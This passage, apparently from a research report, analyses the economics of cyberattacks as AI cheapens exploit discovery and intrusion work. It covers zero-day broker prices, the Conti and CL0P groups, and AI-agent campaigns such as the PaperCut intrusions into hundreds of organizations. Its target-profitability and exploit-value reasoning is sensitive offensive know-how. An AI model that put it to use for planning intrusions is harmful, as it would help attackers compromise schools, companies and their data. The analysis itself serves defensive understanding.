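Because there were no mass attacks, people disagreed about whether the alarm had been justified. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, thinks it was, and compares PHP2Shell to the year 2000 computer problem, which did little damage because people had worked to prevent it. The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, went offline and came under attack. Its staff used Claude to write fixes for their older versions of PHP and had the site running again within a day.

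Fast repairs probably prevented some break-ins, but they don't fully explain why the first days were quiet. By 23 October, HoneyLabs, which monitors decoy servers, had recorded only attempts that would have failed even on servers without the fix. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking in December whether the industry had overreacted.

Nobody could have been sure on 21 October that the exploits would be so unreliable, and Caspers said that German officials had expected attackers to move much faster. For many websites, spending a few hours offline was a reasonable way to avoid a possible takeover. But Shah worries that repeated emergencies will exhaust defenders, who will then respond more slowly when a vulnerability appears that is easy to exploit on a large scale.

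## What exploit prices reveal about scarcity and demand

If AI has made exploits easier to produce, they should be getting cheaper to buy. Yet in April 2026 a broker in the United Arab Emirates was still offering up to $7 million for an exploit that takes over an iPhone. Offers like this don't prove that the best exploits are as scarce as ever, although some people in the security business treat them as proof. They don't show that anyone was paid that much, and buyers of exploits pay for very different things.

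### What each buyer pays for

Software makers pay bug bounties, rewards for reporting a flaw privately. The maker needs only enough evidence to confirm and fix the flaw, not an exploit that stays secret and works every time. Google paid more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Some security companies also buy flaws and pass them on to the maker. One of them, TrendAI, runs the Pwn2Own contest, which offers cash prizes for breaking into fully updated devices.

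Brokers buy zero-days for governments and don't tell the software's maker. They want working exploits, which for a well-protected phone or browser usually means a full chain, or a set of exploits that together get past every layer of protection. They pay most for "zero-click" chains, which work without any action by the victim. Part of the price is for secrecy, because an exploit loses most of its value once the maker fixes the flaw.

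Some governments buy access to particular people's phones instead of buying exploits. According to a leaked price list, the Israeli spyware company NSO Group charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to target ten iPhone or Android users in 2016. The list is cited in *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of court records, leaks and press reports. Two such customers would together have paid $2.3 million, more than the $1.5 million the broker Zerodium was offering for an iPhone exploit that year.

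BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, studied zero-day advertisements from January to October 2026 on private forums where criminals trade exploits. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers and the website software WordPress for 15%, and some deals closed in under six hours, according to Antipov's *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (2026). CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that 77% of the vulnerabilities on sale had no public description. The sellers may have kept these vulnerabilities secret, or some may not have existed, since BI.ZONE offered no independent confirmation that the exploits worked.

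A single flaw can have several prices. In 2007 the security researcher Charlie Miller described selling a Linux zero-day to a US government agency. The agency had offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux but eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. Another agency had offered $10,000.

Pesoli and colleagues say that an exploit's price depends on its usefulness to the buyer, its scarcity and exclusivity, the legal risk, and whether the buyer has a cheaper way to reach the same goal. The cost of production limits supply but doesn't set the price by itself. We therefore can't infer an exploit's production cost from its price, or the reverse.

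### Advertised prices and confirmed sales

The $7 million offer comes from Crowdfense's April 2026 price list, which TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* reproduces. Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for a zero-click iPhone chain, $5 million for an Android one, and $1.5 million for a full chain against desktop Chrome. It offered up to $100,000 for an exploit for a Cisco or Fortinet company firewall.

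Operation Zero, a Russian broker, has advertised up to $20 million for phone exploits. In March 2025 it offered up to $4 million for a full chain of exploits against the messaging service Telegram, SecurityWeek reported. Zerodium, the first broker to publish a full price list, appears to have closed in early 2025.

The best evidence of what Operation Zero pays comes from the prosecution of Peter Williams, then an executive at Trenchant, which makes exploits for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight exploit components from Trenchant and sold them to the Russian broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (February 2026), the contracts were worth up to $4 million and Williams received $1.3 million.

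*Confirmed Historical Prices* compares the average payment of about $162,000 per component with the $20 million offer to show how far advertised prices exceed real ones. The comparison is unfair because the court records don't identify the products, and a component may be only one part of an exploit chain. In one case, the agreed price seems to have matched the advertised one. Zetter, in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*, reports that a December 2023 contract was for $2 million, consistent with a bounty Operation Zero had advertised that September.

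But Williams didn't get all the money at once. The contracts generally promised a first payment once the buyer confirmed that the code worked, and more if it kept working. For an exploit he sold in June 2025, he was to receive $300,000 and then two payments of $100,000. He had received the first payment by August, when he confessed. Zetter adds that the court documents don't state the total he collected, so the $1.3 million may be too low.

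Older deals don't show a consistent discount either. Emails leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, show that a seller first priced a Windows exploit at $150,000 and sold it for $95,000, and that the price of an Adobe Reader exploit fell from $100,000 to $80,500. But *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organization RAND, quotes a firm whose prices were three to five times those on Zerodium's public list. The rule of thumb in *Confirmed Historical Prices*, that brokers pay 30% to 70% of what they advertise, may hold on average, but these cases don't establish it.

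| Price | What it was for | Kind of figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $7 million | Zero-click iPhone chain, Crowdfense | Advertised | April 2026 |
| $2 million | Unidentified component, Operation Zero | Contract | December 2023 |
| $1.5 million | Chrome chain on a desktop computer, Crowdfense | Advertised | April 2026 |
| $500,000 | Unidentified component, Operation Zero | Contract, at least $300,000 of it paid | June 2025 |
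| $250,000 | Chrome chain on Windows, Google | Paid as a bounty | 2026 |
| $100,000 | Cisco or Fortinet firewall exploit, Crowdfense | Advertised | April 2026 |

The largest contract in the Williams case was for less than a third of Crowdfense's top price and a tenth of Operation Zero's. The most comparable products are the two Chrome exploit chains, for which Crowdfense offers six times what Google paid. Some of that difference is a premium for secrecy, and some may exist because Crowdfense's figure is an offer rather than a payment.

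Criminal asking prices are lower still, and less reliable. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) reports that a seller asked $80,000 in May 2026 for a zero-day in Joomla, another program for building websites. The same company's *Sale of a 1-day with mass shell access* (2026) describes a seller who asked $11,000 for a flaw in an unnamed product, said to affect about 1,000 systems, or about $11 for each system the buyer could try to break into.

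### Reading a price without knowing the volume

Suppose 20 exploits of one kind sell each year for $1 million apiece. Cheaper discovery lets researchers offer more of them, so the price falls to $700,000 and sales rise to 30. If government buyers lost interest instead, the price might also fall to $700,000, but sales would drop to 12. Somebody who sees only the price can't tell these cases apart. If supply and demand both grew, the price could stay at $1 million while sales doubled.

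Nobody outside the trade knows how many exploits are sold. The nearest substitute is the number of zero-days that defenders catch attackers using. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 90 in 2025, 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. These counts leave out every attack that went unnoticed and give an exploit used against one journalist the same weight as one used against a thousand companies, so their apparent stability doesn't show that harm was stable. They also mostly predate models that could build exploits reliably.

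When discovery becomes cheap and the price stays high, the buyer is probably paying for something else that is still scarce. A Chrome exploit chain from August 2026 gives some idea of what that might be. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes how the security company XBOW built it in six days, with about $40,000 in AI charges. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, the researcher who directed the AI agents, said that such a chain used to take a team of four six to nine months, which is 24 to 36 person-months of skilled work.

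The six days followed months of preparation, and XBOW's first Chrome chain had taken two months. People also chose the targets, challenged the agents' results and decided which pieces to join. So the cost of production fell a great deal, but the work still required skilled judgement. We can't infer from Google's $250,000 reward whether the market price fell too, because Google sets the reward and can leave it unchanged whatever a chain costs to make. XBOW sells AI security testing, so it has an interest in advertising its speed.

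The value of secrecy is easier to see in the price of exploits that raise a user's privileges on a machine. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for a zero-day of this kind on Windows or Linux. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models built exploits of the same kind from known flaws for about $1,270 to $2,000 each. Most of the $100,000 therefore pays for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and the latest updates don't fix. If AI also makes finding such flaws this cheap, prices in this part of the market are likely to fall early.

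An exploit can sell for a low price and still do a lot of harm. TrendAI argues that exploits for firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network are underpriced for the access they give. Crowdfense offers at least twenty times as much as Pwn2Own for a phone exploit chain, but for a home router the ratio can be as low as two. TrendAI sells security products and runs a bounty programme, so it gains if defenders worry more about these devices and researchers send it more flaws. Low prices are also what we would expect if these flaws are easy to find, even if exploiting them does a lot of harm.

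TrendAI says state attackers like these exploits because they are "affordable enough to burn". An agency that has paid $7 million for an iPhone exploit chain will choose its targets carefully. It can be much less careful with a firewall exploit, which may let it into hundreds of organizations. The cheaper exploits on the list may well do more total damage than the most expensive ones, so a fall in price could be a bad sign.

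### Price and use in a criminal market

*Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) uses better data than anyone has for the government market. Allodi infiltrated a prominent Russian criminal forum, collected information on the exploits traded there from 2010 to 2017, and matched them with Symantec's records of attacks. The forum was for people who wanted to infect large numbers of computers, and zero-days and targeted attacks were not traded there.

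Exploits that forum members discussed more were more likely to turn up in real attacks, and expensive exploits were used less on a large scale. This link between price and use is some of the most direct evidence that the cost of an exploit holds back at least one kind of attacker. It fits the later finding by Allodi and colleagues that mass attackers put off building new exploits while their old ones still work.

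This evidence doesn't prove that making exploits cheaper would increase attacks by the same amount. A seller might charge a lot for an exploit because only a few people are allowed to buy it, in which case the restriction would explain both the high price and the limited use. Attacks could also cause some of the discussion, since people talk about tools that work.

Over the period, the forum gained members and exploits, and prices rose. More supply alone would have pushed prices down, so demand was probably growing faster than supply, or the exploits were getting better. Allodi also found that sellers had begun to rent out exploits, which appeared to cut buyers' costs drastically. The price of an exploit can therefore rise while the cost to each attacker falls, and the attacker's cost is what affects the number of attacks.

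### The half-day argument

Before AI, a zero-day could last for years. Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 vulnerabilities and their exploits from 2002 to 2016, about 40% of which were still not public. They estimated that the average zero-day lasted 6.9 years before public discovery. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Building a working exploit took a median of 22 days after someone found an exploitable flaw. Other people found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a given stockpile within a year.

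A buyer could thus put three weeks' work into an exploit that might last nearly seven years. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, thinks the 6.9-year figure almost certainly overstates how long a zero-day lasts now (*What Is a Bug Worth?*, 2026). This is his opinion about 2026 rather than a new measurement.

In *Introducing the Half-Day*, Claudia d'Antoine (2026), who runs the offensive security company Margin Research, calls the shorter-lived kind of zero-day a "half-day". It is an exploit for a flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, in software that AI models search so heavily that somebody else will probably find the flaw soon. A half-day is briefly worth as much as any other zero-day, but may then become worthless or turn up in a rival's collection. She expects the most popular software to be affected most, because the AI companies have hired many of the best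 researchers and are training models on those targets.

Her main evidence is the surge in published vulnerabilities, which she concedes is an imperfect guide to the number of useful exploits. She gives no prices. XBOW's experience offers a little support. One version of its chain nearly failed because Google already knew about one of the flaws.

Ondrej Vlcek of AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability discovery, concludes from the same market that discovery is not becoming a commodity. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, he points out that brokers' top prices rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and to between $7 million and $9 million today. He argues that if AI had made discovery cheap, the extra supply would have pushed these prices down.

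These are advertised maximums, and Vlcek cites no completed sale at such a price. The timing also doesn't support his argument, because Crowdfense was already offering $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits in 2024, before models could find serious flaws in well-tested software. Its offer was the same in April 2026. The unchanged price might mean that the best exploits are as hard to find as they were in 2024, or that Crowdfense hasn't updated its list.

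Vlcek and d'Antoine disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Vlcek accepts that a flaw anyone can find by asking a public model stays exclusive for almost no time. He thinks the valuable flaws are the ones these models miss, and says different search tools find sets of flaws that barely overlap. The open question is how many flaws in a phone or browser public models still can't find. Contract prices from late 2026 would help answer it, but none are public.

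Both companies have a stake in the answer. AISLE wants customers to believe that a general-purpose model isn't enough, and Vlcek ends by offering an audit. D'Antoine advises government buyers to work more closely with their suppliers, which would benefit a company like hers.

### Whether shorter lives mean less use

Suppose an exploit gives an intelligence agency access worth $1 million a year. If the exploit lasts 6.9 years, the agency would pay up to $6.9 million for it, ignoring interest. If it lasts six months, the agency would pay up to $500,000. The maximum price falls by 93%, although the agency wants access as much as before and exploits are no easier to make.

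To keep its access for the full 6.9 years, the agency would now need about 14 exploits in succession, costing roughly $7 million in total. An outsider would see lower prices and more sales, just as if supply had increased, but the agency would be spying on the same people for the same length of time. Even the number of exploits sold is therefore a poor guide to harm when exploit lifetimes change.

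A short life also gives a buyer reason to use each exploit more widely. Each new victim adds to the risk that a defender will notice the attack and the maker will fix the flaw. Suppose that breaking into one more organization is worth $50,000 to the agency but raises the chance of discovery by two percentage points. If the exploit's future use is worth $6.9 million, the agency holds back because the extra attack has an expected cost of $138,000, but if that value is only $500,000, the expected cost falls to $10,000 and the agency goes ahead.

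For this reason d'Antoine expects buyers to use half-days quickly. But some operations take too long to prepare. If an attack requires $700,000 of preparation before it yields anything, an exploit worth $500,000 isn't worth using, even if the agency gets it for free. Shorter exploit lifetimes should therefore discourage slow operations and encourage quick ones against many victims. An extortion group that can reach hundreds of companies in a weekend loses little if the flaw is fixed the following month.

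Governments may hold back from using an exploit even when it is about to expire, because the harm from getting caught doesn't shrink as expiry nears. Ellis calls an exploit that defenders have caught "worse than worthless", because it can reveal who was behind the attack, expose techniques the attacker uses elsewhere and cause a diplomatic row.

Spies can also get inside before a flaw is fixed and leave themselves a way to return, as the attacker did in the PHP2Shell campaign against firewalls. When one flaw in a chain stops working, the chain's owner may be able to replace it. XBOW had built its chain from swappable parts, so it replaced the failed one with a spare. Williams agreed in one contract to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Cheap discovery shortens the life of each flaw but also makes replacements cheaper, so a buyer with a steady supply may never lose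 access for long.

The owner of an exploit about to lose its value also has less reason to keep it from others. Resale was already happening when exploits lasted longer. US officials say Operation Zero sold some of Williams's tools to at least one unauthorized user, and Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians. Williams admitted that his actions had cost his employer $35 million, many times what he received.

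Exploits can spread even further. ForkLog's *The zero-day market* describes Coruna, a collection of 23 iPhone exploits that Google's threat researchers reported in March 2026. Attackers had used it to spy on Ukrainians. Another group later put it on fake cryptocurrency and financial websites, where it stole data from visitors' phones, including the contents of their digital wallets.

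## The cost of running an attack after the exploit exists

An attacker who gets an exploit cheaply or for free still has to choose targets, rent infrastructure, work inside each victim's network and avoid arrest. Some of this work and expense comes once per campaign, some every month whether or not an attack succeeds, and some again with each victim.

The difficulty of avoiding arrest depends more on who the victims are than on how many there are. An attack on one fuel pipeline can bring more police attention than a hundred attacks on small firms.

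| Operating cost | Once per campaign | Every month | For each victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Listing systems that run the product | Updating the list | Judging what the owner could pay |
| Infrastructure | Setting up servers | Rent and replacements | Little |
| Work inside the network | Preparing tools | Wages and upkeep of the tools | Exploring and taking control |
| Avoiding arrest | Creating false identities | Vetting staff | Depends on who the victim is |

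### When the average victim isn't worth attacking

Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a paper they first released in 2011, tried to explain why so many careless people come to no harm. About 20% of internet users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet fewer than 5% lost control of an account in a year. The explanation they propose is that attackers go after ordinary users in bulk and can't tell beforehand who is careless. The attack therefore has to pay on average, across everyone the attacker tries. In simplified form, it is worth making only if:

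(1 − *b*) × *N* × *g* > *C*

Here *N* is the number of people attacked, and *g* is the average gain per person, counting zero for everyone who resists. Banks and other companies block a share *b* of that gain, and attacking all *N* people costs *C*.

Suppose 1% of people use their dog's name as their banking password, and an automated search can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. If all three are independent, the attack opens one account in a million. If that account holds $100, an attacker who tries a million people gets $100. But the method is obvious, so perhaps a hundred attackers try it, all of them reach the same account, and each gets $1 on average. An attacker then profits on average only if trying a million people costs less than $1.

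Careless users are safer when other people are careful, or careless in a different way, because an attack that works on few people may not be profitable. Even a profitable attack may go unused if a better one exists. Researchers found a way to fool European card terminals that ask for a PIN, but thieves had little reason to use it because they could use American cards in the same shops without a PIN.

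The model leaves out spies, people seeking revenge, and anyone targeting a particular victim. It covers attacks on consumers rather than companies, and Florêncio and Herley didn't measure what attackers spend. But the rule that an attack must make money on average applies just as well to an extortion group that breaks into companies by hand. Such a group has far fewer potential victims and spends far more on each.

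When an attack takes work for each victim, the attacker has to choose victims well. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* distinguishes these attacks from ones that cost little more when they reach twice as many people. Suppose one target in 10,000 would be profitable, and an attacker who works by hand needs one attempt in 20 to pay off. The attacker must then find a visible feature, such as industry or location, that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Few features are that informative, so most profitable targets escape.

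If AI made each attempt 90% cheaper, one success in 200 would be enough, and the feature would need to be only about 50 times as common. The attacker could profit with much poorer information about who is worth attacking. Herley concluded in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that only a tiny fraction of users would ever face an attack that took individual effort, which was reasonable when a person had to supply that effort.

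### What criminals spend on labour

The best accounts of a criminal group's spending come from Conti, a Russian-speaking extortion group. A Ukrainian researcher leaked its internal messages in February 2022. *Money Over Morals* (2023) used more than 168,000 of these messages to trace the group's Bitcoin payments, and identified $31.2 million in expenses. At least $21.9 million, or 70%, went to salaries. Another $3.8 million reimbursed staff for tools and services, and the rest went to Bitcoin addresses that received both salaries and reimbursements.

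One manager's budget at the ransomware group Conti gives a rough idea of how much the group spent on finding vulnerabilities. It covered 81 people at $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 each. The 22 people on the reverse-engineering and research teams, whose work was closest to discovery, cost $35,847 a month, about a quarter of the total. Discovery's true share was probably smaller, because these teams likely had other duties and the budget excludes Conti's affiliates, the outside partners who carried out attacks for a share of the ransom.

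*Money Over Morals* found 17 ransom addresses from which the money went straight to two wallets in a fixed proportion, most often 20% to Conti and 80% to the affiliate, or $800,000 of a $1 million ransom for the affiliate. The affiliate's share also covered risk and often negotiation, so it wasn't purely a wage. Still, it suggests that people who could take an attack all the way to a ransom demand were much scarcer than programmers paid $1,800 a month.

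The journalist Brian Krebs's site Krebs on Security (2022) reported that Conti was very good at finding new victims but surprisingly bad at holding on to them. Several times a week, staff begged their managers for money to pay overdue bills for servers and other services. In September 2020 an employee reported that the group had forgotten to renew an internet domain and had probably lost control of infected computers because of it. Many employees complained of working for days without a break. Some spent their shifts repeating the same tests every few hours because antivirus software kept changing. So many people quit that Conti was always recruiting.

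Avoiding arrest made recruitment harder. Conti sometimes dismissed many employees at once after a security breach, and its recruiters hid the nature of the work from some applicants. One group's choice of victim could also make operating harder for other groups. After a different group attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021, President Biden threatened action against ransomware networks, and three criminal forums banned advertisements for ransomware.

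Other cybercrime services have had staffing problems like Conti's. For *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues interviewed people who ran booter services, which knock websites and video-game players offline for a fee, and searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. Most of the people they interviewed spent most of their time on maintenance and support. Competent people willing to manage servers were scarce, and a service could quickly lose its reputation when one left. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, the researchers' later post on Light Blue Touchpaper, adds that people are far more likely to leave this work because they burn out than because they are prosecuted.

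Collier and colleagues held only eleven interviews, all with people willing to talk, and booters are a much simpler business than extortion. But Conti's messages contain the same complaints. This kind of labour is easy to overlook because almost every cybercrime gets reported as sophisticated, however ordinary it was (Collier and Clayton, 2022, *A “sophisticated attack”?*). Much of the work is dull rather than difficult, so an AI system doesn't have to be highly capable to take it over.

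### Looking for the expensive stages

If AI lowers the cost of some stages of an attack more than others, it would help to know which stages were expensive in the first place. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to find out. The paper compares its method to measuring inflation. Economists track the price of a basket of goods, and the framework would track the cost of a basket of typical attacks.

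The team studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents, and chose seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malicious software and zero-day attacks. They then used expert estimates and data from past breaches to look for each chain's bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, skill or effort from attackers.

Finally, Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges chosen to match the bottlenecks. It solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and identification, 30% on developing malicious software, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that AI evaluations had concentrated on exploitation and neglected stages where models were already more useful to attackers.

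Measuring cost stage by stage is a sound approach, but these results are out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash was weak at exploitation, whereas by 2026 models were building hundreds of working exploits. The 12,000 records show what people tried to do with AI but not whether it worked. They also come from Google's threat researchers, who have much better information about some attackers than others. Rodriguez and colleagues concede that estimates of what each stage costs are subjective.

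A model's test score also doesn't measure how much the model saves an attacker. A model that succeeds 40% of the time at a task a person could do in ten minutes saves very little. The chains end once the attacker has achieved their goal in the victim's systems, such as copying files. They don't include getting paid, so the framework can't detect a bottleneck at that stage.

### The PaperCut campaign

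In the summer of 2026 an attacker automated much of the work that Conti had paid people to do. On 27 August PaperCut, which makes print management software, announced two vulnerabilities in its products. The security company GreyNoise had been watching a server belonging to the attacker since early July and recorded the attack. The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, started work on 31 August, used AI to develop exploits, and broke into a real organization in just under four hours.

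The next day the attacker launched hundreds of AI agents, which broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. By the end of 2 September they had broken into at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so American companies' restrictions on their own models didn't prevent the attack. GreyNoise describes a single attacker but doesn't establish whether this was one person or a team.

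If a person needed four hours for each server, all 440 would take 1,760 hours, or more than ten months of full-time work. At Conti's average pay, the wages would be only about $19,000, which many criminal groups could afford. But one worker would reach most of the servers long after their owners had time to install the fix. Forty-four people could finish in a week, if the group could find, vet and supervise them. The agents' main advantage was therefore probably that they worked quickly and didn't have to be recruited, rather than that they saved on wages. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a separate investigation, also emphasizes how much less human effort it took to develop the attack, keep track of hundreds of targets and retry failures.

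The agents collected login details from 280 of the 440 servers, but took full control of the network at only 12 of the 395 organizations, or 3%. This doesn't show that the other 383 resisted the attack, because the attacker didn't follow up every break-in straight away. Where the agents took full control, they needed between 5 and 144 minutes. Ordinary defences also helped in some cases, and a web firewall stopped at least one attempt.

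The victims weren't obviously worth much. Schools and other educational organizations owned 204 of the servers. GreyNoise attributes this to PaperCut's customer base rather than the attacker's preferences. The agents made it easy to reach many organizations, but somebody still had to work out which of them could pay. GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker meant to extort the victims or pass the access to someone else, and it gives no figure for losses or for what the campaign cost.

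### Automation spreads to other attackers

AI agents can also do some of the work of choosing targets. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a campaign that the security company Palo Alto Networks analysed in July 2026. The operator sent one instruction and left the rest to an AI agent. The agent found only 84 live installations of one product and estimated that probably none were exploitable, so it compared how widely ten other product families were used and moved on to a more promising one. The agent was doing the calculation in Florêncio and Herley's model, so the operator no longer had to spend time on it.

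Attackers don't need to build such systems themselves. The ARTEX framework uses an AI model to run penetration tests, which are authorized break-ins that test an organization's defences. Security companies linked it to intrusions by state-aligned hackers, and its developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October 2026. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that an English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. Researchers counted 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal.

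The number of people who used the tool to attack anyone is unknown. Many of the control panels in the total belong to researchers and professional testers, and a panel that moves to a new internet address is counted twice. Half of the panels stayed visible for eight days or less, so moves could have inflated the total substantially. But about 4,200 were online in the last week alone, whereas fewer than ten a week had been appearing in August. The tool clearly spread, and removing the original did not stop it.

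Google's threat researchers reported in November that both state-backed hackers and criminals were increasingly using generative AI in their operations (Arghire 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). Some were using frameworks in which several AI agents work together to get through the stages of an intrusion faster. Since both groups are adopting AI, the PaperCut campaign probably wasn't an isolated experiment, though faster intrusions don't necessarily mean more victims or larger losses.

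### Why cheap operations make discovery matter more

AI that automates operations can increase harm without anyone finding a new vulnerability. Suppose an attack on a small company earns $3,000 on average, counting failures, and costs $4,000 to run. An exploit that works against 100 such companies is worthless to a criminal, even if it's free, because each attack loses $1,000 on average. If AI reduces the operating cost to $400, each attack makes an average of $2,600 and the exploit is worth $260,000. Old n-days that criminals had ignored could become worth using.

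Cheaper operations also change the effect of cheaper discovery. When each attack costs $4,000 to run, cutting the exploit's price from $50,000 to $500 leads to no attacks. When each attack costs $400, an attacker needs 20 victims to recover the price of a $50,000 exploit, but only one to recover the price of a $500 exploit. Together, the two reductions can therefore make it profitable to attack software with only a few users, which neither would do alone. In the earlier $100,000 campaign, making operations 90% cheaper would raise discovery's share of the total cost from 20% to 36%.

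Unlike an understaffed group, one with hundreds of agents can attack every reachable user of a product in two days, and then needs another way in. Saxe argues that vulnerability research isn't what limits most attackers. That may therefore have been true in the past but become less true as attackers automated the rest of their work.

Competition among attackers could also limit the harm from extra attacks. When many groups run similar tools against the same public flaw, they end up in the same networks. In Florêncio and Herley's model, if ten attackers reach one victim, each can expect to gain only a tenth of what the victim could lose. Some of the extra attacks then add little harm, although a company could also suffer several extortion attempts in a row. A group avoids this competition if it has a vulnerability that nobody else knows about, which gives it a reason to pay for discovery even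 when public flaws are plentiful.

### What stays scarce

Large automated campaigns are hard to hide. GreyNoise was already watching the PaperCut attacker's server before the campaign began, and worked around the clock with other companies to warn victims. Blackpoint found that the attacker had left a directory of tools, target lists and results open on the internet. A small, slow operation might have avoided this attention. An attacker who wants to stay in a network for months still has to be careful, which is harder with hundreds of agents working at once.

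The agents also made mistakes that a cautious criminal would want to avoid. The attacker had told them to leave alone a list of 28 countries that began with Russia and China. Russian-speaking criminals commonly avoid victims in Russia and neighbouring countries so that the police there will ignore them. Yet about 20 of the 440 servers were in countries on the list, including one each in China and Kazakhstan. If an agent attacks the wrong organization, the police could stop ignoring the attacker, and more computing power can't restore that protection.

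An attacker with faster agents still needs buyers for the stolen data or victims who agree to pay. An attacker described by GreyNoise got into 395 organizations in about two days, and GreyNoise reported no payment from any of them.

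## Turning access into money

Criminals can't spend stolen passwords or copies of a company's files, so they have to turn them into money. Two studies from 2011 suggest that this step was already the hard part of some crimes, because criminals had far more access than they could cash out.

### More passwords than people to move the money

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, looked at thefts from American consumers' bank accounts. Federal rules limit a customer's loss to $50, and most banks refund all of it. If a password were enough to make a transfer that couldn't be traced or reversed, any dishonest customer could send their savings to a hidden account, report a theft and claim a refund. Banks can afford to promise refunds only because they can reverse or trace nearly every transfer that needs just a password.

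Thieves got around this with money mules. A mule receives a transfer in their own account and sends most of it on through a service such as Western Union, whose payments are final. Many mules thought they had found a job working from home. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief sends a mule $9,000 from a victim's account, and the mule keeps $900 and forwards $8,100. When the bank discovers the fraud, it takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The account holder recovers everything, and the mule loses the $8,100 that went to the thief.

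Most mules lasted for a single transfer. One network of infected computers was collecting about 300,000 banking passwords a year, so thieves would have needed roughly as many mules to use them all. Cisco claimed in 2010 that stolen logins might outnumber available mules by up to 10,000 to one. At anything like that ratio, a thief with twice as many passwords can pick richer accounts but can't empty many more of them.

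Criminals offered stolen logins for at most about 5% of the money in the account. Florêncio and Herley infer that emptying the account was worth the other 95%. But they also describe these markets as full of cheats, and buyers would pay little for a login that might be fake even if emptying accounts were easy. Reversed transfers are firmer evidence that emptying accounts is hard. Florêncio and Herley cite five thefts from small American organizations in which thieves tried to take about $5 million, and banks blocked or reversed about 80% of it.

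In the second study, *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues tried to find out which of spammers' resources would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam in 2010 and placed more than 100 orders for the drugs, replica watches and pirated software on sale. A domain name cost less than $1 in bulk, and a thousand hijacked computers in Asia cost $5 to $10. But just three banks handled the card payments for over 95% of the advertised goods, and finding a new bank took days or weeks.

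Each mule could move only a little money, so the shortage of mules limited how much thieves could steal. Spammers also had few banks to choose from, but one bank could process all the orders they brought in. More spam therefore meant more sales as long as the bank cooperated, though the business could collapse if the card companies cut the bank off.

Cryptocurrency has since weakened both limits, because no bank has to approve a payment and none can reverse it. Professional launderers have also multiplied. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, $16.1 billion of it through Chinese-language networks. Known ransom payments that year came to about 1% of the $82 billion, so extortion groups are unlikely to run short of launderers, though they are short of victims who will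 pay.

### CL0P's five campaigns

The extortion group CL0P has used one method five times since 2021. Coveware, which helps extortion victims respond and negotiate, describes the method in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026). The group buys a zero-day in a product that many companies use to store or transfer files. It copies as much data as it can before anyone notices, then threatens to publish each company's files unless the company pays. Each extra victim costs the group very little, because it doesn't lock anything and often doesn't enter the victim's own network.

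| Campaign | Organizations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | 100 or more | about 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | about 20% | 20 to 30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | about 2.5% | 50 to 75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none recorded | none recorded |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | hundreds | very low | unknown |

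MOVEit affected about 20 times as many organizations as GoAnywhere, and about two and a half times as many victims paid. At the midpoint of each range, about 2,400 additional victims led to about 38 additional payments, or one for every 63 additional victims.

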